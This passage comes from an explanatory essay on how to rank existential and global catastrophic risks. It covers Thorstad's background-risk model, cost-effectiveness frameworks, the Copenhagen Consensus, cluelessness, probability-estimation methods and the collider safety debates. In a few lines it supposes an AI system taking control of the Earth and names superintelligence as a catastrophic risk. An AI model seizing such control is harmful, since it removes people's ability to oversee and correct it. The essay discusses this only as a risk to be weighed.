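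V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Call the sum in the brackets S. Multiplying S by (1 − r) simply removes its first term, so S − (1 − r)S = 1 − r. This means that rS = 1 − r, and

V = v(1 − r)/r

The whole future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything afterwards, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore

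fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk means more danger to remove but less future to protect. Halving a 20 per cent risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries, while halving a 2 per cent risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50 centuries. Both gains are worth half a century.

Half a century of human life is an enormous benefit, and *High risk, low reward* allows that reducing existential risk could be very valuable. But the gain can never exceed the value of one century, so it no longer outweighs every alternative. An action that removes only a trillionth of this century's risk is worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

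Thorstad tries several ways to restore the larger figure. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, the gain rises to fv/r, but with a 20 per cent risk per century, a one-tenth cut is worth only half a century. If value grows with the square, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first, the same cut is worth four and a half centuries. If value does not grow, even cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

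Thorstad criticises Bostrom's calculation for the same reason. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving for ten million centuries, the risk in each century would have to average no more than about two in a million, which is around 100,000 times lower than 20 per cent. Thorstad concludes that a reduction in risk that looks minute may actually be very large.

### How background risk can reverse a ranking

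Thorstad also applies the point to an existing estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had calculated the benefit of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level. They assumed that 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years if no such catastrophe occurred. Thorstad added the other dangers that might end humanity during that time. He took about $100 for each year of life saved as a rough benchmark for the best global health work. With the third of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of biological risk, the results were as follows:

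| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18–50 |
| Total extinction risk of 20% a century, programme works in every century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total extinction risk of 20% a century, programme works only in this century | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total extinction risk of 1% a century, programme works only in this century | $1,800–5,000 |

The programme beats global health work on the original estimate and loses on all the others. With the first and highest of the three estimates of biological risk, it still beats the benchmark in the last case, at $13 to $50. Even with the same values and the same knowledge about malaria, whether the catastrophic danger ranks above the immediate one depends on how dangerous the other threats are and how long the programme's effects last.

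### When the danger is temporary

The priority of preventing extinction returns if the risk is high now but will soon become low, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk is r for the next N centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level s. The safe future that follows is worth v(1 − s)/s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

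The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds one century's value. The second is the increase in the chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by what that period is worth, and it has no such limit. Thorstad works out the gain from reducing this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20 per cent. The table gives it in centuries of human life:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
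|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the risk stayed at 20 per cent for ever, the gain would be 0.1. The same action becomes up to 1,600 times more valuable if the dangerous period is short and followed by great safety, but its value barely changes if the period is long. *High risk, low reward* compares this with a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. It makes sense for them to spend a great deal on staying alive if the danger will last a weekend, but if it will last a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

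Thorstad doubts that safety will come soon enough. Some writers hope humanity will become wiser, but they do not explain how wisdom would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In his model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who think the risk is high blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A few colonists on Mars would provide little protection against an AI system that had taken control of the Earth.

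These objections leave the hypothesis unproven. They don't show that it is very unlikely, which is the weakness that Thorstad's opponents have exploited.

### Replies to Thorstad

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether the field had an accepted answer. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gave one based on uncertainty about the model. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing, and only a 10 per cent chance that, having escaped one catastrophe, it would get that far before another, then preventing a catastrophe is about 100 times less valuable. But Bostrom's larger estimates of the future population run to 10⁵², so dividing by 100 does not change the conclusion.

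Thorstad's own table supports this reply. Suppose a reader gives a 1 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01 per cent, and a 99 per cent chance to a constant risk of 20 per cent. The expected gain is

(0.01 × 160v) + (0.99 × 0.1v) ≈ 1.7v

That is 17 times the gain under constant risk, and nearly all of it comes from the scenario the reader considers very improbable. The reader would have to give that scenario less than about one chance in 1,600 for it to contribute less than the constant-risk one. Since Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument, he needs a reason to be that confident, and doubts about particular arguments for future safety don't justify such confidence.

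But the reply raises the question of small probabilities again. Readers can make the expected gain as large as they like by imagining safer and safer futures, unless they also judge those futures correspondingly less likely. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be a strange coincidence if probability always fell in proportion to value. That may be right, but nobody has a good way to estimate how fast it falls. People who distrust expected value in such cases will see the size of the result as a reason to doubt the method.

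Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a civilisation in space might create vast numbers of happy digital minds within 10,000 years, so humanity would not need to last very long for its future to be worth protecting. He admits that this might make it more valuable to settle space faster. If so, even people who care mainly about the far future would have another goal to weigh against preventing extinction.

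The most common reason to expect lasting safety is artificial intelligence. Bentham's Bulldog thinks very advanced AI might nearly eliminate the risk of extinction for billions of years. *High risk, low reward* sets that possibility aside as too large for one paper. Many longtermists also consider AI the greatest existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that doubts about this danger could make poverty, global health and climate change more attractive priorities. Someone who doubts that AI will become so powerful has two reasons to give existential risk lower priority, because the present danger is smaller and the main route to later safety is less likely.

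In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model that Thorstad used so that the risk can change over time in more complicated ways and an action's effects can last for different periods. He then tests how sensitive the result is to each assumption. Such tests help someone ranking dangers more than another estimate of the future's value would, because they can show which assumptions would change the order.

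### What people still have to agree on

Bostrom's argument doesn't require people to agree on exactly how much future lives count. Someone who gives them a tenth of the weight of present lives can reach the same conclusion as someone who gives them a thousandth. But both must agree that the weight isn't zero, that they shouldn't discount future lives merely for being distant, that small changes in probability can decide the matter, and that the danger will eventually pass. A reasonable person could reject any of these points, which would remove most or all of the argument's force. People therefore still need agreed criteria, but on a few questions of principle, where compromise is harder than on the size of the weights.

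Shulman and Thornley's argument requires much less agreement, and they claim less. Almost everyone counts the deaths of people alive today as a loss, so people with very different values could accept that governments should spend more on preventing pandemics. That judgement is only about whether governments now spend enough on one danger. It doesn't rank pandemics above malaria or show which catastrophe should come first.

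The order among the catastrophes still depends on the criterion. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years but only a 0.1 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from one, because humanity would probably recover. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 3 per cent. Engineered pandemics are therefore 30 times as dangerous as nuclear war if the criterion is the chance of existential catastrophe, but nuclear war may well come first if it is the chance of killing billions of people. Shulman and Thornley accept that a government guided mainly by the far future would probably move some money from nuclear risks to pandemics and AI, while one guided by the lives of its present citizens would not.

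## The case for ranking actions instead of dangers

A government that moves money from nuclear risks to pandemics is choosing between programmes, and the programme that does more good may not be the one aimed at the larger danger. Some people would therefore rank programmes by how much they reduce danger, rather than rank the dangers themselves.

Suppose that danger X threatens 1,000,000 expected deaths and danger Y threatens 100,000. A billion dollars would remove 0.1 per cent of X or 5 per cent of Y:

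X: 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 deaths prevented

Y: 0.05 × 100,000 = 5,000 deaths prevented

The money should go to Y, although X is ten times as large. Spending on Y prevents more deaths as long as Y is more than a fiftieth the size of X. An official can therefore choose without knowing which danger is larger, but she needs to know roughly what each programme would achieve. If the money removed only 0.5 per cent of Y, it would prevent 500 deaths, and it should go to X instead.

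### Good done per extra dollar

Effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, often compare problems with a formula that has three factors:

importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra dollar. "Tractability" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because the formula counts separately how much money a problem already receives. If the world now spends $10 billion a year on X and $1 billion on Y, the earlier example works out like this:

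| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (deaths prevented per 1% of the danger removed) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Tractability (% of the danger removed per 1% more spending) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Neglectedness (% more spending per extra $1 billion) | 10 | 100 |
| Deaths prevented per extra $1 billion | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The formula is true by definition, so anyone who can estimate the last row directly doesn't need it. It is useful when people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. Neglectedness is usually the easiest part to estimate, since it comes from budgets.

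Neglectedness matters because the first money spent on a problem often achieves more than later money. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) models research problems and derives a formula for the expected benefit per dollar, similar to the three-factor models of GiveWell and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In a simple version of such a model, every doubling of total spending has the same chance of solving the problem, say 10 per cent. If researchers have spent $10 million so far, another $10 million has a 10 per cent chance of success. If they have already spent $1 billion, the chance is only about 0.14 per cent. But donors may also neglect a problem because nobody has found anything that works.

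When dangers differ enormously in size, size can still determine how actions rank. The 2025 paper *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is one in 100,000 a year and the next largest is one in ten billion. Removing a tenth of the first then does 20,000 times as much good as removing half of the second. So a ranking of actions will look much like a ranking of dangers if the dangers vary far more in size than in how easily money reduces them.

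### All the catastrophes in one model

Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, propose to study all such risks together and judge each action by its effect on the total. If P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, Pₐ the probability with it, C its cost and S the severity of a catastrophe, then

expected cost-effectiveness = (P₀ − Pₐ) ÷ C × S

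They treat S as the same for every action, so it does not affect comparisons between two ways of preventing catastrophe. They admit that this ignores differences between catastrophes, since humanity might recover from one but not another.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, shows how to calculate the total. If the dangers are independent and have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

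1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

The relative size of two dangers matters less when one action reduces both. If three dangers have chances of 2, 1 and 0.5 per cent over some period, the total is about 3.5 per cent. Removing 70 per cent of the largest danger lowers the total to 2.1 per cent. A food stockpile that halves the chance of catastrophe from each of the first two lowers it to 2.0 per cent, so at equal cost the stockpile is slightly better. It would have the same effect if analysts had mixed up the chances of the first two dangers. Barrett uses food stockpiles as an example because they could help people survive both a nuclear war and an asteroid impact. Baum and Barrett make a similar case for spare capacity in supply chains.

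The sizes of the risks matter a great deal when an action reduces one danger and increases another. GCRI, the institute that Baum and Barrett founded, gives the example of nuclear power, which can reduce the risk from global warming but increase the risk of nuclear war. Baum and Barrett also consider the decision to launch an artificial superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than humans. It might cause a catastrophe or help to prevent several others, so deciding whether to launch it requires estimating both the risk it poses and the risks the world would face without it.

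Even a correct ranking of actions may not tell an official what to fund. Baum and Barrett compare the choice to packing a knapsack, where one large item may leave no room for several smaller ones. Suppose the budget is $100 million and nobody can fund part of a project:

| Project | Cost | Risk removed (in arbitrary units) | Risk removed per $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | 12 | 2.0 |
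| 2 | $50 million | 9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | $50 million | 8 | 1.6 |

Project 1 ranks first, but funding it leaves too little money for either of the others. Funding projects 2 and 3 instead removes 17 units rather than 12. The official needs the best set of actions, which may not include the top-ranked action.

### The Copenhagen Consensus

The best-known attempt to rank actions across very different problems began in 2004, when the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg brought eight eminent economists to Copenhagen. Their task was to decide how governments could best use an extra $50 billion to advance global welfare, particularly in developing countries. Specialists wrote papers on ten problems, from civil war to dirty water, and other specialists criticised the papers. The economists then each ranked the proposals, mainly by costs and benefits, and combined their lists by taking the median.

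The Copenhagen Consensus panel put the control of HIV/AIDS first, because $27 billion would prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010. Food supplements came second, free trade third and malaria control fourth. The three climate change proposals, two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol (a treaty to limit greenhouse gas emissions), came last. The panel expected all three to cost more than they were worth.

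The panel ranked three climate policies and agreed that global warming was a problem, but John Q's post *Copenhagen Consensus* (2004), on the blog Crooked Timber, described the result as "climate change at the bottom of the list". According to The Economist, which supported the project, the panel preferred a carbon tax that would start at perhaps $2 a tonne and rise later, whereas William Cline's climate paper had proposed $150. The panel didn't rank the lower tax because nobody had presented it in detail.

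Later panels considered other measures, and the results changed:

| Year | Best-placed climate measure | Plans to cut emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | None above 15th | 15th to 17th of 17 |
| 2008 | Research on low-carbon energy, 14th of 30 | At the bottom |
| 2012 | Research on reflecting sunlight, 12th of the 16 chosen | Not ranked |

In 2009, a separate panel ranked only responses to climate change. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Results* list whitening clouds over the sea first and energy research second. Climate change therefore has no single place in these exercises, and readers can learn little from a list of actions about how serious a danger is.

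The 2008 exercise also shows how much depends on the design of a proposal. Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* reports that spending $800 billion over a century on emission cuts alone would have returned only $685 billion. The economist Gary Yohe and his co-authors had tested that plan but thought it was badly designed, partly because it assumed that only rich countries would limit emissions before 2100. They recommended combining emission cuts, energy research and health measures, with benefits of 2.7 times the cost. The panel preferred research alone, which another economist thought might return 11 times its cost. Lomborg and Yohe still disagreed about this choice in *It's not about us* (2008), a joint article that followed a public quarrel. Yohe's group argued that research would lose much of its value if people had no financial reason to adopt the new technology. Both men accepted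 that some combination of measures was necessary, which is hard to express in a list that scores each measure separately.

### Small budgets and distant benefits

The economist Jeffrey Sachs thought the 2004 panel had answered the wrong question. In *Seeking a global solution*, he calculated that its budget of $50 billion over five years was about 0.03 per cent of rich countries' income, and argued that such a small sum favours cheap, specific schemes over large ones. The panel rated malaria and HIV programmes "very good" but a general expansion of basic health services only "fair", even though the paper it had commissioned on disease said both programmes would need stronger health services to succeed. Sachs also objected that the panel included no natural scientists or public-health specialists and had only five days to review more than 30 proposals.

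Sachs's criticism shows that the list gives little guidance on what governments should do with a hundred times $50 billion, but not that malaria control was a bad use of the original sum. A larger budget need not reverse the order of two projects, and donors often have only a small amount to add. The organisers ran into the same difficulty in 2012. *Copenhagen Consensus 2012* (2012) quotes the economist Richard Tol, who explained that the panel had left out emission cuts because their scale was not comparable with that of the other projects.

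Times Higher Education's *$50 billion* defended the choice of panel on the grounds that only economists can set economic priorities between global warming and disease. But economists disagree about the discount rate, one of the assumptions that matters most. Cline's main proposal had benefits of twice its costs in his own model, which used a much lower rate than the other papers. He proposed about 1.5 per cent a year, while the panel preferred a rate close to 5 per cent. Preventing a dollar of damage a hundred years from now is worth about 23 cents today at 1.5 per cent and less than one cent at 5 per cent.

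Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, in *Discounting Disentangled*, later asked more than 200 experts which discount rate governments should use for long-term projects. The answers ranged from 0 to 10 per cent and averaged 2.27 per cent. More than three-quarters were comfortable with 2 per cent, at which a dollar a century from now counts for about 14 cents. A panel from the same profession could have scored Cline's tax much higher without changing any of his estimates of damage.

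The Economist, whose correspondent attended the private discussions, rejected the suspicion that Lomborg had rigged the result. All eight economists had agreed about the climate proposals, and a youth forum that heard the same presentations ranked climate change ninth out of ten. This is fair evidence against rigging, but weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because both groups relied on those presentations.

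### What people have to know about actions

The 2004 panel agreed that civil wars do enormous harm, even more than people generally assume. It said that measures against them would rank very high if anyone could expect them to work, but it did not trust the proposals enough to rank them. Ranking actions had solved one problem but created another, because the panel left out 21 of the 38 proposals for lack of information about their costs and effects.

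Ranking actions sometimes requires less knowledge than ranking dangers. Researchers can give bed nets to some villages and not to others, then compare the death rates. They learn how many deaths the nets prevent without estimating how many people malaria kills worldwide. Nobody can run a similar trial on a treaty to prevent nuclear war. Researchers would have to estimate both the probability of war and how far the treaty would reduce it, and errors in the two estimates multiply. If each estimate could be off by a factor of ten, their product could be off by a factor of a hundred.

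A cautious panel tends to favour what it can measure. According to The Economist, the economists on the 2004 panel leaned towards proposals "where there seemed less to go wrong". That is sensible when money is scarce, but it pushes catastrophes down the list for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do. The panel's list of ten problems did not include nuclear war or asteroids, so it could not have ranked any action against them.

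Economists have since done more work on catastrophes. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* reviews this work and cites an earlier survey in which measures against disasters had a median benefit of about four times their cost. Most of these disasters, such as floods, have happened often enough to leave records. For global catastrophes, the review finds that most models treat each danger independently, most studies examine only one danger, and economists still dispute the discount rate. Its own model estimates the benefit of halving all the risks that humans wholly or partly cause over the next hundred years. The model does not compare particular measures, so someone would still have to find out which ones could halve those risks.

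Barrett suggests treating research as one of the actions to compare. Research is generally most valuable when it has a good chance of changing the choice. In the example of X and Y, it would be worth checking whether the programme against Y removes 5 per cent of the danger, because action against X would come first if the true figure were below 1 per cent. Refining the estimate of X's size would matter only if X might exceed five million expected deaths.

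### Cluelessness

Research can't reveal most of what an action will eventually lead to. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Almost any action affects who meets whom and which children they have, and these effects spread for as long as there are people, so anyone can foresee only a tiny part of an action's consequences. Lenman concludes that a theory which judges actions by all their consequences gives people very little guidance.

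Hilary Greaves argued in "Cluelessness" (2016) that many such cases are harmless. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant or prevent one, but there is no reason to expect either, so the two possibilities cancel out in a calculation of expected harm. She was more worried by what she called complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets save children's lives, but they may also change population growth, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be better in the long run and that it would be worse.

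Andreas Mogensen applied this problem to the priorities of effective altruists in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021). Someone who can't settle on a single probability may have a range of them. Under one rule, she should prefer an action only if it does better than the alternative under every probability in that range. In the earlier example, spending on Y prevents 4,000 more deaths than spending on X. Y still ranks first if the unforeseen effects could favour either programme by up to 3,000 deaths, but the rule doesn't rank the two if those effects could favour either by 20,000. Mogensen argued that a donor who follows the rule may be unable to rank a malaria charity above one that grants wishes to sick children. The result is a partial ranking that orders very few pairs of actions.

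Tyler Cowen replied to Lenman in 2006 that uncertainty about remote effects is no reason to ignore very large foreseeable benefits. That helps if the foreseeable benefit is larger than the range of unforeseen effects, but a clueless person doesn't know whether it is. David Thorstad and Mogensen suggested in 2020 that people may do better by following simple rules that ignore the distant future than by trying to estimate it. Such rules would let ordinary rankings of health programmes stand, but they leave out the distant effects that are supposed to put existential catastrophes first.

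Others conclude that donors should choose actions meant to improve the distant future, such as reducing the risk of extinction. These actions have uncertain side effects too, as the decision about superintelligence shows. Baum and Barrett compare saving one life for certain with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the gamble saves 0.8 lives on average. The gamble seems far better if future generations count too, but the person saved for certain might also have a lasting effect on the future. Baum and Barrett regard which option is better as an open question.

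Cluelessness is a lack of knowledge, but it is a problem only for people who count distant effects. A finance ministry that counts only deaths over the next ten years avoids the problem by choosing a criterion that gives later effects no weight.

### What counts as good done

Ranking actions still requires criteria, because "good done" has to be defined. The critics' complaint that totals hide who is harmed applies to actions too. Poirier (2002), in *It Was the Best of Times, It Was the Worst of Times*, had already complained that global averages in Lomborg's earlier book concealed places where the environment was in a terrible state.

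With Baum and Barrett's formula, people who disagree about how bad a global catastrophe would be can still agree on the cheapest way to make one less likely, provided they treat catastrophes as equally severe. They can't compare a catastrophe with malaria this way, because severity (S) no longer cancels. Barrett reports that published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity, partly because definitions of the term differ. Reducing the chance of one by one in 10,000 is worth $1 million at the lowest estimate, but $10 billion if preventing a catastrophe is worth $100 trillion. Whether that reduction is a better use of money than a bed-net programme of the same cost depends almost entirely on which figure someone accepts.

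Officials can often agree on an action for different reasons. One who considers nuclear war the greatest danger and another who considers a volcanic eruption the greatest can both support food stockpiles. Baum and Barrett also recommend looking for actions that have benefits unrelated to catastrophes. Cycling instead of driving saves energy and improves health, so someone indifferent to climate change may still want more cycle lanes. But popular actions of this kind are not necessarily the ones that reduce a catastrophic risk most, and some important actions, such as redirecting an asteroid, offer little to anyone who isn't worried about the danger.

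## How well the size of an unprecedented catastrophe can be known

The largest catastrophes people fear have never happened, so nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. Yet a ranking can depend on fairly small differences in probability. In the invented example, an error of about a factor of two was enough to move danger C. Estimates of real dangers can differ by much more. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who did such research, used the same model and reached a figure more than ten million times lower.

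### Ten methods of estimation

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) cites that dispute in a review of 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The reviewers rated ten methods for rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), treatment of uncertainty, accessibility (whether a small research group could use it) and utility for policy. The ratings are informal, and the reviewers were less sure of some than of others.

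| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
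| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys that give some people more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument. If a person's place in the order of all human births is like a random draw, there is a 95 per cent chance that the person is not among the first 5 per cent. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so the total should stay below 2 trillion. Different versions of the argument have led to very different conclusions, including a 20 per cent chance that humanity will not survive the next century. None of them uses evidence about any particular danger, so they don't help rank dangers.

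Researchers may extrapolate from smaller events by assuming, for instance, that the chance of an outbreak killing at least x people is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. The chance of at least a billion deaths is then 1/1,000ᵃ of the chance of at least a million, or about 1/32 if a is 0.5 and 1/1,000 if a is 1. If researchers cannot tell from the records of small outbreaks which value is right, their estimate for the large one is uncertain by a factor of about 30.

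Records can also be too short to include rare events. An event with a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year has a 67 per cent chance of not happening in a century. Near misses, such as asteroids that pass close to the Earth, can partly make up for a short record. But no record could include human extinction, because nobody would be left to study it, so humanity's survival may make the past look safer than it was.

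A fault tree breaks a disaster down into the failures that would have to occur first. Suppose two safeguards each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a power cut that disables both, the chance of losing both rises to about one in 900. Simple fault trees handle such connections poorly. Bayesian networks can represent them, but someone has to supply a probability for every connection. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network directly for existential risk.

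The highest ratings went to large scientific models that specialists adapt to extreme cases. These exist for asteroids, influenza and the climate. But a catastrophic result is near the limit of what even these models were built to handle, and scientists can disagree about whether it indicates a real danger or an error in the model.

For other dangers, researchers mostly ask people for their opinions. About 45 per cent of the sources in the review relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. In surveys, multiplying the median answers to two questions can give a different result from the median of the respondents' overall estimates. For example, three experts might put the chance of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Multiplying the two medians gives 25 per cent,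 but the experts' own overall estimates are 9, 25 and 9 per cent, with a median of 9.

Structured methods are meant to improve expert opinion. In the Delphi technique, experts answer questions, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Another approach gives more weight to people with good forecasting records. The Good Judgment Project found that some amateurs, whom it called superforecasters, predicted world events better than professional analysts did, but their accuracy fell significantly for events more than a year away. A prediction market could not reward people for correctly predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings.

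Beard and colleagues found no best method, but they wanted researchers to use structured questioning more. They also complained that researchers kept repeating poor estimates when better ones existed. Ranking dangers is harder still because the good methods are not available for every danger, so comparing asteroids with artificial intelligence means comparing astronomical results with survey results.

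### Baum's reply

Seth Baum responded to the review later in 2020. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his paper, he pointed out that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on how severe an event has to be to count. Beard and colleagues had set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, while other researchers set it at extinction. For a single kind of event,

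probability of a catastrophe = probability of the event × chance that it is severe enough to count

Toby Ord estimates a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war and a 0.1 per cent chance of one that causes an existential catastrophe. This implies that such a war, if it happened, would have about a 2 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Historians and political scientists may know something about how likely a war is, but the 2 per cent figure depends on how survivors would cope with famine and the loss of governments across most of the world, which nobody has observed.

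Baum also noticed that the methods rated well for rigour, uncertainty and utility were generally hard to use, so researchers who want a quick number will tend to get a poor one. But he thought numbers were often unnecessary. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and officials often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure. Very few actions have no drawbacks, though, because money spent on one danger is not available for another.

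Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that there is a trade-off between rigour and ease of use. They argued that researchers could still easily improve on both, since the field had neglected some simple steps. For example, writing down one's assumptions takes little time, and a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are. They also said that the right kind of estimate depends on its purpose.

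### When the calculation may be wrong

Even a careful calculation can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the scientists' argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

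A safety report can give only P(X|A). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in 10,000. The answer is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

That is about one in 10 million, roughly 100 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is one in 1,000, which makes the overall chance just over one in a million.

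A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of medical publishing in which between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff make mistakes in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses, even though lives depend on getting them right. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important. If the theory, the model and the calculation each have a 99.9 per cent chance of being adequate, the chance that all three are adequate is about 99.7 per cent.

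Doubts about an argument can raise a very small probability much more than they can lower it. If the calculated figure is one in a billion, they can lower it by at most one in a billion but could raise it by far more. The same doubts hardly affect an estimate of 10 per cent.

This can make disasters harder to rank. Suppose scientists estimate the probability of one disaster at one in a billion and another at one in a trillion. If both arguments have the same chance of being flawed, and failure would be equally serious, the formula gives about one in 10 million for each, and the thousandfold difference between the estimates almost disappears.

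A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and this adds only one in 10 billion to the probability of disaster. But two arguments that rest on the same theory are not independent. People using the formula must also choose P(X|not A), usually with very little evidence. If it is one in a million instead of the example's one in 10,000, the estimated probability of disaster falls from about one in 10 million to two in a billion. The formula is therefore better for exposing false confidence than for producing a reliable estimate.

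### The collider debate

Physicists faced this problem before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York in 2000. Some people feared that its collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert all the matter on Earth into strange matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and two teams also argued from observation. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for billions of years and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. The teams used such facts to calculate upper limits on the risk.

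Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that the limits on the risk were much less reassuring than they sounded. One team's main limit was two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. With 6 billion people on Earth, that allows for up to 120 expected deaths. The other team's most cautious limit was one in 100,000, which allows for up to 60,000. In the first version of its paper, this second team had described even a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". It removed such remarks after Kent criticised them, but by then Brookhaven had used the original paper to reassure the public.

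Kent stressed that these were upper limits, not estimates, and that the true risk could be zero. He objected that physicists had decided for everyone else how much risk was acceptable, without comparing it with safety standards in other fields. He estimated that consistency with existing radiation policy would require a chance of catastrophe below about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations were ignored. It is hard to see how a single argument could demonstrate that. If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about one in a trillion a year.

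An older example suggests that people can use such figures loosely. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The scientific analysis of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere contained no such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made it up.

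Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva as a test case. The main worry was that it would create microscopic black holes. Physicists replied that it probably would not, that any black holes it did create should evaporate, and that if they did not evaporate, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Together these arguments are stronger than a single calculation, because the argument from stars is meant to hold even if the theory of evaporation is wrong. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is no evidence about whether the original risk was one in a billion or one in 10 million, since safety was almost certain either way.

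### Ord's table and the forecasting tournament

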